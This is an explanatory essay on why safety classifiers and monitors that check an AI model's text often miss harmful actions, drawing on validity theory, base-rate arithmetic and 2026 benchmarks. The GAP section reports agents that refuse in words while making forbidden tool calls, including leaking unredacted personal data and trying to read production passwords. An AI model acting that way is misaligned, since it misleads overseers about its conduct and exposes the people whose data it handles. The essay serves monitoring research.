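# When safety classifiers answer a narrower question than the decision requires

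## What does it mean for a classifier to answer a narrower question than the decision?

Companies that build and run AI models rely on automated checks because people cannot read everything a model writes or does. Some checks run on test prompts before release, and others run on every message or action while people use the model. Many of these checks are classifiers, programs that assign an input to a category such as harmful or harmless. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model or block an action. A classifier can categorize inputs accurately and still be a poor guide to such a decision, because it usually answers a narrower question than the decision requires.

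Suppose a drug company gives an AI agent (a language model that can also operate software) access to a clinical trial database. A contractor with no right to the data asks for the patient records. The agent replies that it cannot share them, but in the same step it sends the database a command that exports them to the contractor's folder. A text filter reads the reply, finds no patient data or other harmful content, and lets the step go ahead.

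The filter made no error, since the reply contains no patient data. It answered the *measured question*, which is the one that a classifier's labels and test data make it answer, in this case "does this text contain harmful content?" The company needed an answer to the *decision question*, which is the one that should settle what to do, in this case "will letting this step run cause harm?" The right answer was no to the first question and yes to the second.

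A filter like this one usually computes a score, say between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold set by its operator. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent's apology might score 0.02 and pass. A miss is a case that the classifier should flag but doesn't. A false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses and increases false alarms.

The export command is a *tool call*, a structured command, such as a database query or a payment, that a model uses to act on another system. Evaluators measure the *refusal rate*, the share of test requests that a model declines in its written reply. The agent's apology would count as a refusal.

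Some checks use the model's internal computations instead of its text. As a language model computes each next word, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a *direction* in that space can be written as n weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the point's position along that direction. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations. Its score is often such a sum, for example along a direction that tends to separate honest replies from dishonest ones.

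### How the two questions come apart

The drug company's filter classified the wrong object, because it assessed a text when the harm lay in an action. A classifier's question can also differ from the decision's question in attribute, unit, population or outcome.

| What differs | Measured question | Decision question |
|---|---|---|
| Object: text or action | Does the reply contain patient data? | Does the tool call export patient data? |
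| Attribute: danger or permission | Is deleting a database a dangerous command? | Did someone entitled to do so approve deleting this database? |
| Attribute: falsehood or intent | Is this statement untrue? | Is the model trying to make someone believe an untruth? |
| Unit: message or whole case | Does this message ask for something harmful? | Do the forty messages in this conversation add up to a harmful plan? |
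| Population: test or deployment | Does the model refuse the prompts in a test set? | Will it refuse what users send next month? |
| Outcome: rule broken or harm done | Did the reply break a content rule? | Did anyone come to harm? |

A single measure can be narrower than the decision in several ways. A refusal rate, for example, covers only text responses to test prompts, and it depends on a rule about what counts as declining. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets with fixed scoring. It criticizes evaluators for conflating measures such as refusal rates with real-world outcomes, since halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm that people suffer. It also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks their designers defined in advance, which widens the gap between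 test and deployment. How much any such gap matters depends on what share of harmful cases show what the classifier looks for, and on how common harmful cases are.

### Why this differs from ordinary error

Suppose the company buys a filter that never makes a mistake about what a reply contains. The agent then writes the same apology, word for word, in two separate steps, but in the second step it also exports the records. The company should allow the first step and block the second. A filter that reads only the reply receives the same input both times, so it gives both steps the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

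Suppose the filter's score f(t) depends only on the text t, while the harm h(t, a) also depends on the action a. When the same text occurs with a harmless action in one case and a harmful action in another, a verdict based on f(t) is wrong in one of the two cases, whatever f is. Training on more replies would not fix this, because the filter has to receive the tool call to distinguish the two cases.

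In other cases the input is adequate and the problem is the labels. Suppose a classifier is trained to predict whether annotators labeled a statement true or false. Annotators label both lies and honest mistakes false, so even a classifier that predicts the labels perfectly does not distinguish between them. Giving the classifier more input would not fix this, though relabeling the statements might.

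Testing reveals ordinary errors if the labels are sound and there are enough examples. It usually doesn't reveal a mismatch between the classifier's question and the decision, because the test labels answer the same question as the training labels. *Measuring What Matters*, Schwartz's essay on AI evaluation, compares validation to checking work against an answer key, and reserves the word "validity" for what the criteria should be and whether the test can measure them. By that standard, the drug company had validated its filter, but nobody had asked whether the criteria were right.

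The mismatch can also produce needless blocks. The same flawless filter would stop a reply that quotes a patient's results to that patient's own doctor. The filter correctly classifies the reply as containing patient data, but the company obstructs medical care by blocking it.

### Validity belongs to a use of a score

Psychologists worked on this problem decades ago with tests of intelligence and personality. Their term *validity*, in its most common modern sense, means how well evidence and argument support a particular interpretation and use of a score. So the question "is this test valid?" is incomplete unless we also say how the scores will be interpreted and used.

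*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an example that applies well to classifiers. Suppose scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam. Anyone who wants to predict sweaty palms needs only that number and a description of the experiment. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, for example, in which case a threat to the students' finances should give a different result.

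Proneness to anxiety is a *construct*, an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes the scores reflect. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Testers support their reading of a score by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. This is why Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The drug company's filter gives good support for the inference "this reply contains no patient data" but almost none for "this step is safe".

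The test theorist Michael Kane made this into a working method in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). He asks testers to write down the whole chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from a score to a statement or an action, then collect evidence on the most doubtful parts. Decisions add their own assumptions, including some about the relative value of the possible outcomes. A company that lets a step run at a score of 0.02 has made an assumption about how bad a leak would be compared with a delay, even if nobody wrote it down.

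Measurement researchers use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's terms for the three parts of each inference in such a chain. The *data* are what the tester has, here a score of 0.02 for the reply. The *claim* is what the tester wants to conclude, here that this step is safe to run. The *warrant* is the general statement that would justify going from the data to the claim, here "when an agent's reply contains nothing harmful, its step does no harm". Once written out, this warrant is plainly false for an agent with tools. It was much closer to true for a chatbot that could only produce text, and a company that kept its filter when it gave the model tools would have changed the warrant without changing the classifier.

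A practical guide to Kane's framework, *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, divides the chain into four inferences:

1. **Scoring** turns an observation into a score. Did the filter read the apology correctly? It did.
2. **Generalisation** treats the score as a sign of performance across the test setting. Would the filter do as well on other replies of the kind in its test set? The company probably has figures on this.
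3. **Extrapolation** treats test performance as a sign of performance in the real world. Does a clean reply mean that the agent behaved well? The chain breaks here.
4. **Implications** carry the result into a decision. If the agent did behave well, should the step run without a human look at it?

Most published accuracy figures for classifiers are evidence about scoring and generalisation. The guide recommends putting the effort into the most questionable assumptions. For a safety decision, those will often be the assumptions that come after scoring and generalisation.

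In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane holds that more ambitious claims need more support. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that support for what a score means and support for using it are incompatible concerns, and that treating both as "validity" has held the field back. His distinction is similar to the one between measured and decision questions. Whether or not both are called "validity", evidence that a score means what its makers intend does not by itself justify acting on it.

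### A stricter demand: the attribute must exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this framework. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results, so correlation is not enough. Suppose every role-play in a test set contains a lie, and no lies occur elsewhere. A role-play detector would match the labels for lying perfectly but would not measure lying, because role-play, not lying, causes its scores to vary.

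Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied this condition to a safety score in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asking whether the HELM Safety benchmark suite measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They thought this tendency was a good candidate for a real attribute because an identifiable part of training produces it. Four of the suite's datasets might plausibly measure it, but on three of them nearly every model passed nearly every item. That left HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 usable prompts.

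The HarmBench average appears to blend several tendencies, at least for this pool of models. If one tendency drove the results, a statistical model that ranks the AI models along one dimension should predict withheld results about as well as a model with several. But the best one-dimensional model had a prediction error of 0.322 (log-loss, where lower is better), while a model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the broad claim is no longer justified, though narrower claims about particular behaviours can still be.

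*Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) compares Kane's and Borsboom's accounts of validity. For Kane, validity is a property of how test scores are interpreted and used. It comes in degrees and takes the consequences of testing into account. For Borsboom, validity is a property that a test either has or lacks, and it depends only on whether the attribute being measured causes the differences in scores. Only Borsboom's account requires the attribute to be real.

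Borsboom's condition alone cannot protect the drug company. Patient data in a text is a real attribute, and its presence raises the filter's scores, so the filter is valid in Borsboom's sense, but the records still leave the company. Kane's longer chain is more useful for decisions because it extends to the action.

The stricter condition matters most when a score is labelled with a word like "safety". Yu and colleagues argue that safety emerges from interactions between systems, users and contexts. If they are right, there may be no single attribute inside a model for a safety score to detect, and the score is more like a cost-of-living index, whose compilers choose the items and the weights. A company can defend using such an index for a stated purpose, but it can't conclude from a higher total that one model has more of a single attribute called safety than another.

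Two evaluators can also disagree about what "safe" means without realizing it. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two testers, one who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and one who includes repressed hostility. They pointed out that evidence that persuades the second tester that a test works may persuade the first that it fails. The same can happen if one evaluator uses "safe" to mean "declines harmful requests" and the other uses it to mean "causes no harm in use."

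The existence question is harder to avoid with "intent." If a probe detects an intent to deceive, the model must have some internal state that works as an aim, and that state must affect the score. If there is no such state, the probe measures something else, however well it matches its labels. A developer following Kane can make a weaker claim, for example that high scores correlate with false statements in a given set of test scenarios. That may be enough for a system that only selects replies for human review. But a developer who takes a low score as proof that a model has no hidden aim is making the stronger claim, which accuracy on labelled falsehoods does not establish.

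## How can a classifier with good scores lead to bad decisions?

An example shows how much harm a classifier can miss when it answers a narrow question. Suppose the drug company's agents take a million actions in a month, and 100 of those actions do harm. In 30 of these, the agent's reply contains harmful text, such as patient data. In the other 70, the reply looks clean and the harm is entirely in the tool call. The company runs its text filter on every reply and blocks the action whenever the filter flags the reply.

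This filter makes a few mistakes, unlike the flawless one imagined earlier. It flags 95% of replies that contain harmful text and 1% of replies that don't. Those would be respectable results on a benchmark of harmful text.

### Coverage limits what the filter can catch

*Coverage*, written c, is the share of harmful cases that show the thing the classifier looks for. Here it is 0.30. Write r for the classifier's recall on that thing (the share of such cases that it flags, here 0.95) and f for its flag rate on everything else (here 0.01). Then:

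recall on the harm that matters = r·c + f·(1 − c) = 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.292

So the filter catches about 29 of the 100 harmful actions, one of them more or less by accident. A perfect text filter would catch 30. Improving r from 0.95 to 1 would catch 1.5 more harmful actions a month. Doubling coverage to 0.60, perhaps by running an equally good filter on the contents of some tool calls, would catch about 28 more.

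In a test set of harmful and harmless text, every harmful item contains what the filter is designed to detect, so coverage, c, is 1. To estimate c for its own agents, the company needs a sample of harmful actions collected without using the filter's definition of harm.

A classifier can cover too little of what a decision requires even when both concern text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose language models with dedicated moderation models on the same items from several safety benchmarks. ShieldGemma, a dedicated model whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items. A monitor also adds little by flagging a harmful request that the model would refuse anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that, with false alarms held to 1%, seven monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as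 answered ones, even though most of the monitors were good at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones.

### When harm is rare, most flags are wrong

The filter also raises false alarms. Of the million actions, 999,900 are harmless, and if their replies contain no harmful text, the filter flags 1% of them, or 9,999. Together with the 29 real catches, that makes 10,028 flags, of which about 0.29% are correct. Someone reviewing them all would read about 340 false alarms for each harmful action they found.

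Better coverage would barely help. Even if every harmful action came with harmful text, the filter would catch 95 of them, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. The problem is the *base rate*, the share of the classifier's inputs that are harmful, which here is 1 in 10,000. For half of the filter's flags to be right at its present coverage, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.003%.

The problem persists at much higher base rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) considers 100 user queries, 8 of them malicious, and a detector that correctly classifies 90% of the malicious queries and 90% of the benign ones. The detector flags about 7 malicious queries and 9 benign ones, so 44% of its flags are correct. The 8% comes from studies of real chatbot traffic, and the paper uses it as a rough stand-in for how often agents misbehave, though agents may misbehave much less often.

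The benchmark tests whether a monitor can tell from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that the agent is heading for something unethical. At an 8% base rate, 35% of Gemma 3 27B's flags were right, and it missed 14% of the unethical cases. All of GPT-5.4's flags were right, but it missed 31% of the unethical cases. No model in the comparison missed 25% or fewer while getting at least 70% of its flags right.

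GPT-5.4's perfect precision (the share of flags that are right) is less reassuring when the events to be flagged are rarer. The full benchmark has 1,000 trajectories, about half of them ethical. A monitor that raised no false alarms on 500 ethical trajectories could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, by the usual 95% bound. In the drug company's traffic, that rate would produce about 6,000 false alarms a month.

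### The threshold depends on what a flag sets off

Whether 0.29% is too low depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose q is the probability that a particular action is harmful. If the company acts on the flag, it pays the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − q. If it does nothing, it pays the cost of a miss with probability q. Acting is cheaper on average when

(1 − q) × cost of false alarm < q × cost of miss

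and rearranging gives the rule: act when

q > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss).

Mistakes do different amounts of harm depending on the response, so different responses to the same score need different thresholds. In the invented figures below, the harm from a miss includes only what the response would have prevented.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when q exceeds |
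|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Block the action | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Report the user to the police | 950 | 50 | 95% |

An unnecessary warning wastes a few seconds of attention. A false police report can do someone lasting damage, and once the company has blocked the action, a correct report may prevent little further harm. Given these consequences, a 30% probability of harm justifies a warning and a block but not a report. A company that used a single 50% threshold for all three would block too rarely and report people far too often.

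The text filter's flags don't justify any of the three. If the company knows only that the filter flagged an action, q is 0.29%, and acting makes sense only if a miss is at least 340 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true when the response is very minor, such as sending the case to a second, slower classifier.

Human review adds a third option to the calculation. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies gates that keep adversarial documents out of a retrieval system, assigns separate losses to a miss, a false block and a review. Suppose a review has a loss of 2 in the table's units and reviewers are always right. Review is then better than letting the action through when 2 < 40q, which means q is above 5%, and better than blocking it when 2 < 10(1 − q), which means q is below 80%. So the company should send actions with q between 5% and 80% to a person and automate the rest.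 Reviewers who make mistakes would narrow that range.

The ratio of penalties for the two kinds of error is a policy choice, and it can change the threshold a lot. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) used language models as code reviewers and raised the penalty for wrongly accepting a change to 10 and then 20. If the penalty for wrongly rejecting a change is 1, the rule is to reject when the probability of a fault exceeds 1/11 (about 9%) in the first case and 1/21 (about 5%) in the second.

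### A score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of harm

The rule needs a probability, but most classifiers output a score that only looks like one. A score is *calibrated* if 20% of the cases that score 0.2 are harmful, and likewise for every other value. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. The standard correction, temperature scaling, converts each score to log-odds and divides by a constant fitted on labelled examples. The best constant ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. For the Llama model, this correction lowers a score of 0.99 to about 0.62.

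This repair cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed none of Hu's decisions, but only because they used a threshold of 50%, and dividing log-odds by a constant never moves a score across 50%. The repair can change decisions at the other thresholds in the table. For example, the Llama model's original score of 99% would have triggered a police report, but its repaired score of 62% would not.

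Even a calibrated score is accurate only at the base rate used to calibrate it. Half of Hu's test items are harmful, so the starting odds of harm are 1 to 1. If a classifier calibrated on such a set gives an action a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the evidence has multiplied the odds by 9. In the drug company's traffic, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, so the same evidence raises them to 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. This assumes that harmful cases look the same in both settings and that harmless cases do too, which often won't be true. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* identifies the assumption that fails in its own setting as calibration at the base rate where the gate runs.

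A company that cares mainly about false alarms can try to control their rate directly, for example by choosing the threshold that flags 1% of harmless examples in a validation set. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConformalGuard* that this does not guarantee a 1% rate in deployment. Their method sets a more cautious threshold for each level of intervention, with a guarantee that accounts for the limited number of examples. Guarantees of this kind generally require the harmless inputs in deployment to resemble the examples. On email data with a 2% base rate, the method avoided 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails with a fine-tuned BERT classifier. They also found that scores from prompted commercial models took only 10 or 11 distinct values, which limits the choice of thresholds. A company may be unable to set a threshold of 95% for one response and 99% for another, because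 the model never outputs a score in between.

### Averages can hide the errors that matter

Developers often compare classifiers by a single number, such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). A program that labels every input "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p of unsafe inputs. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), even though it does not distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones.

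Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked this out for R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads stored records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe, so p is 0.527 and labelling every record unsafe scores 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they evaluated, all released in 2024–25. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they can all tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

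Two other models on the same benchmark had nearly equal F1 scores but made opposite kinds of errors. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records and caught roughly 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B cleared only 4% of the safe records and caught nearly all of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of about 0.70. If Llama were used to approve or block an agent's actions, it would stop nearly all legitimate work, but a developer who saw only F1 would think it was interchangeable with o3-mini.

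PreAct-Bench is split evenly between ethical and unethical cases, so a classifier that always answers "unethical" gets an F1 score of 0.667. The smallest model tested, Qwen3 0.6B without reasoning, scores exactly 0.667 in all five domains. Its average is therefore higher than GPT-4o's, which is 0.613.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe cases that a classifier gets right. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, no better than a coin flip. The measure separates o3-mini (0.76) from Llama 3.1 8B (0.52). But it gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight. If 100 actions in a million are harmful, one miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms, a ratio few companies would choose deliberately.

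Hu's alternative is to state the ratio and calculate. If one miss is as bad as k false alarms, the average cost per case is

(1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × k × miss rate.

The table applies this to three of the models Hu measured, all from 2024 or 2025, and to a policy of flagging nothing. Hu treats the Qwen figures as indicative because that model ran at mixed numerical precision.

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost at p = 50%, k = 1 | p = 2%, k = 1 | p = 2%, k = 10 | p = 2%, k = 50 |
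|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.186 | 0.087 | **0.137** | 0.184 | 0.200 | **0.269** |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.057 | 0.249 | 0.153 | 0.061 | **0.106** | 0.305 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.320 | 0.107 | 0.204 | 0.637 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | **0.020** | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Qwen2.5 32B looks best on the balanced test. But at a 2% base rate, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, every one of these models does worse than no moderation at all, because its false alarms do more harm than it prevents. GPT-4.1 mini becomes the best choice when a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and Qwen2.5 32B only when a miss is much worse than that. The models' error rates are the same in every case, so a company can't choose between them from a leaderboard alone. It also needs to know the base rate (p) and how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm (k).

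### Separate rates leave the overlap unknown

Decisions often depend on how frequently two things happen together, such as a refusal in words and a harmful act. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measure how often agents do both. They criticize earlier work for reporting the two rates separately, and say that a model with a 60% refusal rate and an 80% harm-completion rate may have near-zero or near-total overlap.

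Their criticism is right, but near-zero overlap is impossible with those numbers. Out of 100 runs, the model refuses in 60 and harm occurs in 80. Only 40 runs have no refusal, so at least 40 of the 80 harmful runs must also include one. The overlap can't exceed 60, the number of runs with a refusal. In general, for rates a and b, the overlap is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.

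These bounds show, from the separate rates alone, that at least two-thirds of the model's refusals came with completed harm. In other cases, the bounds can be too wide to settle a decision. In about 756 runs with a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave a safe-looking text refusal in 266 (35%) and attempted a forbidden tool call in about 84%. Based on those two rates, the overlap could be from 19% to 35% of runs. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 211 runs with both, or 28%.

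The same arithmetic applies when a company installs two monitors that each miss 30% of harmful cases. Multiplying the rates gives the share that both miss, 9%, only if their errors are independent. The true share could be anything from 0 to 30%, and at 30% the second monitor catches nothing that the first one missed. The company can find the true share only by testing both monitors on the same cases.

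### Adjusting refusal rates for how often people ask

Refusal rates raise a base-rate problem of their own, because people ask for some kinds of harmful content far more often than others. Yu and colleagues, in their review of 210 benchmarks, propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common such requests are in practice:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

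The paper illustrates this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and prevalence figures from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The main table swaps the refusal rates and results between violence and sexual content, so those two rows don't match the formula. The appendix lists the values correctly, and the products below use the appendix values.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated frequency | Per million queries |
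|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 11,504 |

The refusal rates all lie between 0.8 and 1, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000. The estimates improve on a raw average, which counts every category as equally common. The individual numbers are much less certain, partly because WildChat is a biased sample of users, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category, and the two sources may define the category differently.

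The formula counts answers but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Eleven answers that encourage self-harm could easily matter more than 11,504 sexual stories. Yu and colleagues therefore add severity as a third factor and apply it to copyright claims against GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate, a 1% share of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. This gives a liability on the order of $10,000 a year.

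They offer this only as an illustration, and the severity figure shows why. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to a few enormous awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which would be about 13 times as high if the awards roughly follow a log-normal distribution with the spread they report. Where losses are very uneven, the rare large ones can account for most of the expected harm, so a typical case is a poor guide to it.

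Users also adapt to refusals, which the formula ignores by treating each query as a separate event with a fixed chance of refusal. Someone who is refused can rephrase the request and try again. If Claude 3 Haiku refused each attempt at a violent request independently with probability 0.848, a user who tried five times would get at least one answer 56% of the time, compared with 15% for a single attempt. Prevalence would also shift as people learned which requests work and told others.

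## Do classifiers of harmful text catch harmful actions?

In the drug company example, 70 of every 100 harmful actions came with a clean reply, but that figure was only an illustration. In 2026 several research groups ran agents and recorded what the agents wrote and what they did. Their results give a rough idea of how often a check on text misses a harmful action.

### A harmful command can contain no harmful words

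A tool call consists of a tool's name and some arguments, such as a file name or the amount of a payment. Whether the call is harmful often depends on a single argument. Cartagena and Teixeira built a simulated pharmaceutical assistant whose query tool can retrieve either a summary of side effects, which is allowed, or patient records, which is not. The two commands differ only in the name of a dataset, and neither contains anything that a classifier trained to recognise threats and bomb recipes would detect.

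Harm can also depend on facts that appear in neither the command nor the reply. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gives an agent that operates a desktop computer the ordinary request to clear a user's YouTube history, in a browser that also contains history from other sites. An agent that clears everything completes the task but deletes records it should have kept. The same click would do no damage if the browser held only YouTube history. It also matters whether anyone approved the action, which can't be determined from the command alone.

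Researchers noticed early that an agent's words and actions can differ. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who built the AgentHarm benchmark in 2024, noted that agents sometimes refused only after using several tools. Kumar and colleagues at Scale AI reported the same year that a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat. Neither group counted how often a refusal and a harmful action occurred together.

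### The GAP benchmark

The GAP benchmark, which Cartagena and Teixeira ran in February 2026, scores both what a model writes and what it does in the same run. It covers six models in six regulated settings: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and software infrastructure. Each setting has four or five simulated tools and seven scenarios in which a user tries to obtain something forbidden, for example by posing as a regulator or inventing a medical emergency. In two more scenarios per setting, the user asks only for permitted data.

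Every scenario runs with three system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model). The neutral prompt tells the model to use its tools to help. The safety-reinforced prompt adds that the model should verify that each action is authorized and explain a refusal instead of calling a tool. The tool-encouraging prompt tells it to call tools first and use all of them. In a third of the runs, software blocks forbidden calls and sends the model a denial message, and in the rest the calls go through. Repetitions and alternative wordings bring the total to 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them with a forbidden request.

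A run is *text-safe* if the model's final reply contains a refusal and none of the personal data that Cartagena and Teixeira planted in the tools. It is *tool-call-safe* if the model never attempted a forbidden call, even one that the software blocked. A *GAP case* is a run that is text-safe but not tool-call-safe, meaning the model refused in its reply but still attempted a forbidden call. The percentages in the table are out of the runs with a forbidden request.

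| Model | Tool-call-safe, neutral prompt | Tool-call-safe, safety-reinforced | Tool-call-safe, tool-encouraging | GAP, neutral | GAP, safety-reinforced | GAP, tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
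| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

The safety-reinforced prompt made every model's actions safer, but 219 GAP cases remained, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 runs that used this prompt. Each of the six models produced some of these cases, and nearly half (108) came from the legal setting. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of the 219 cases and two in the other 52.

Models differed widely in how often they made a forbidden tool call despite refusing in text. With the tool-encouraging prompt, this happened in 7% of the runs where Claude refused and 79% of those where GPT-5.2 did. A low GAP rate doesn't show that a model is safe, because the rate counts only runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call. A model that never refuses therefore has a GAP rate of zero, even if it makes forbidden calls.

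Some runs show how little a model's text can reveal about its actions. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but put the real social security numbers and birth dates in its tool calls. In another run, Claude recognized in its reasoning that the user's prompt was a jailbreak and resolved not to comply. It then reasoned that the tools' access controls would stop anything improper, and tried to read four production passwords and keys.

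### How many of the refusals followed a block?

Some GAP cases are less alarming than they sound because the benchmark counts blocked attempts. Suppose the software blocks a forbidden query and the model then tells the user that it cannot access the records. The scoring program counts this as a GAP case because there was both a refusal and a forbidden call, even though the reply is accurate and the model never obtained the records.

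Cartagena and Teixeira do not report how many of the 219 cases arose this way, but their other figures allow an estimate for the three prompts together. The GAP rates in the table imply about 1,000 cases in all, and a separate analysis found 511 in the runs without blocking. So about half of all GAP cases came from the third of runs in which the software blocked forbidden calls. If the same proportion holds for the safety-reinforced prompt, the forbidden call went through in about 110 of the 219 cases.

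Even in those cases, the refusal being scored came after the tool call, because the benchmark scores only the final reply, which the model writes once it has finished using its tools. A model may have fetched patient records, seen what they were and declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this and argue that the query is itself the violation. Their argument is convincing for a call that sends data out or changes a password, but if the call only reads data, the refusal may have prevented the worse outcome.

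The simulated tools also return all their data to any caller, so the results show what models attempt, not what a system with real logins would allow. In four of the six settings, any call to a data-access tool counts as forbidden, whatever data it requests. When users requested only permitted data, the rules still flagged a call as forbidden in 3.8% of runs, and in 14.2% of DeepSeek's.

The program detects refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot". On a sample of runs, it agreed with a language-model judge 97% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were refusals the program missed, and missing them makes it undercount GAP cases. But phrase matching can't distinguish a refusal to act from a report that the action failed.

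Cartagena and Teixeira also found that blocking forbidden calls did not detectably deter models from attempting them. But their design could hardly have shown such an effect, because a model has no evidence of the blocking until its first forbidden call fails, and by then the run already counts as unsafe.

In about 65% of the runs with a forbidden call, the model also put planted personal data in its final reply. A perfect personal-data filter that reads replies would therefore have about 65% coverage in this benchmark. That is much better than the 30% in the drug company example, but the filter would still miss about a third of the runs with a forbidden call. Coverage would be somewhat higher without the blocking software, which also removes personal data from tool results. Because the reply comes after the call, the filter could keep the data from the person asking but could not undo the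 call.

### Requests that a model refuses in chat

A developer deciding whether to give a model tools may have only chat results to go on. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well such results carry over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half benign. The prompts come in groups of three that share a purpose: a plain chat request, a version with tools, and a version with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Each of the twenty tools has a fixed rule for classifying a call as unsafe. A call might be flagged because it asks for protected data, leaves out a required approval number or contains a word such as "bypass".

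Their main measure, *conditioned divergence*, is the share of harmful requests refused in chat for which the model made an unsafe call in the matched run with tools. For example, Qwen3 14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat but made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289 when it had tools, so its conditioned divergence is 52%.

Conditioned divergence differs from the GAP rate, although Gupta and colleagues describe the two benchmarks as having the same structure. A GAP case is a single run with both a refusal and a forbidden call, which matters to a company that monitors replies. Companies that rely on chat tests need to know about conditioned divergence, which compares two separate runs.

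The table shows the results for the version with tools and no added pressure. The last column is a calculation from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

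A model's refusal in chat partly predicts its actions. Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call on requests it had refused, but the rate fell by about half for Llama and only from 62% to 52% for Qwen. The overall refusal rate is a poor way to compare models, since Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Command R7B's low divergence is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

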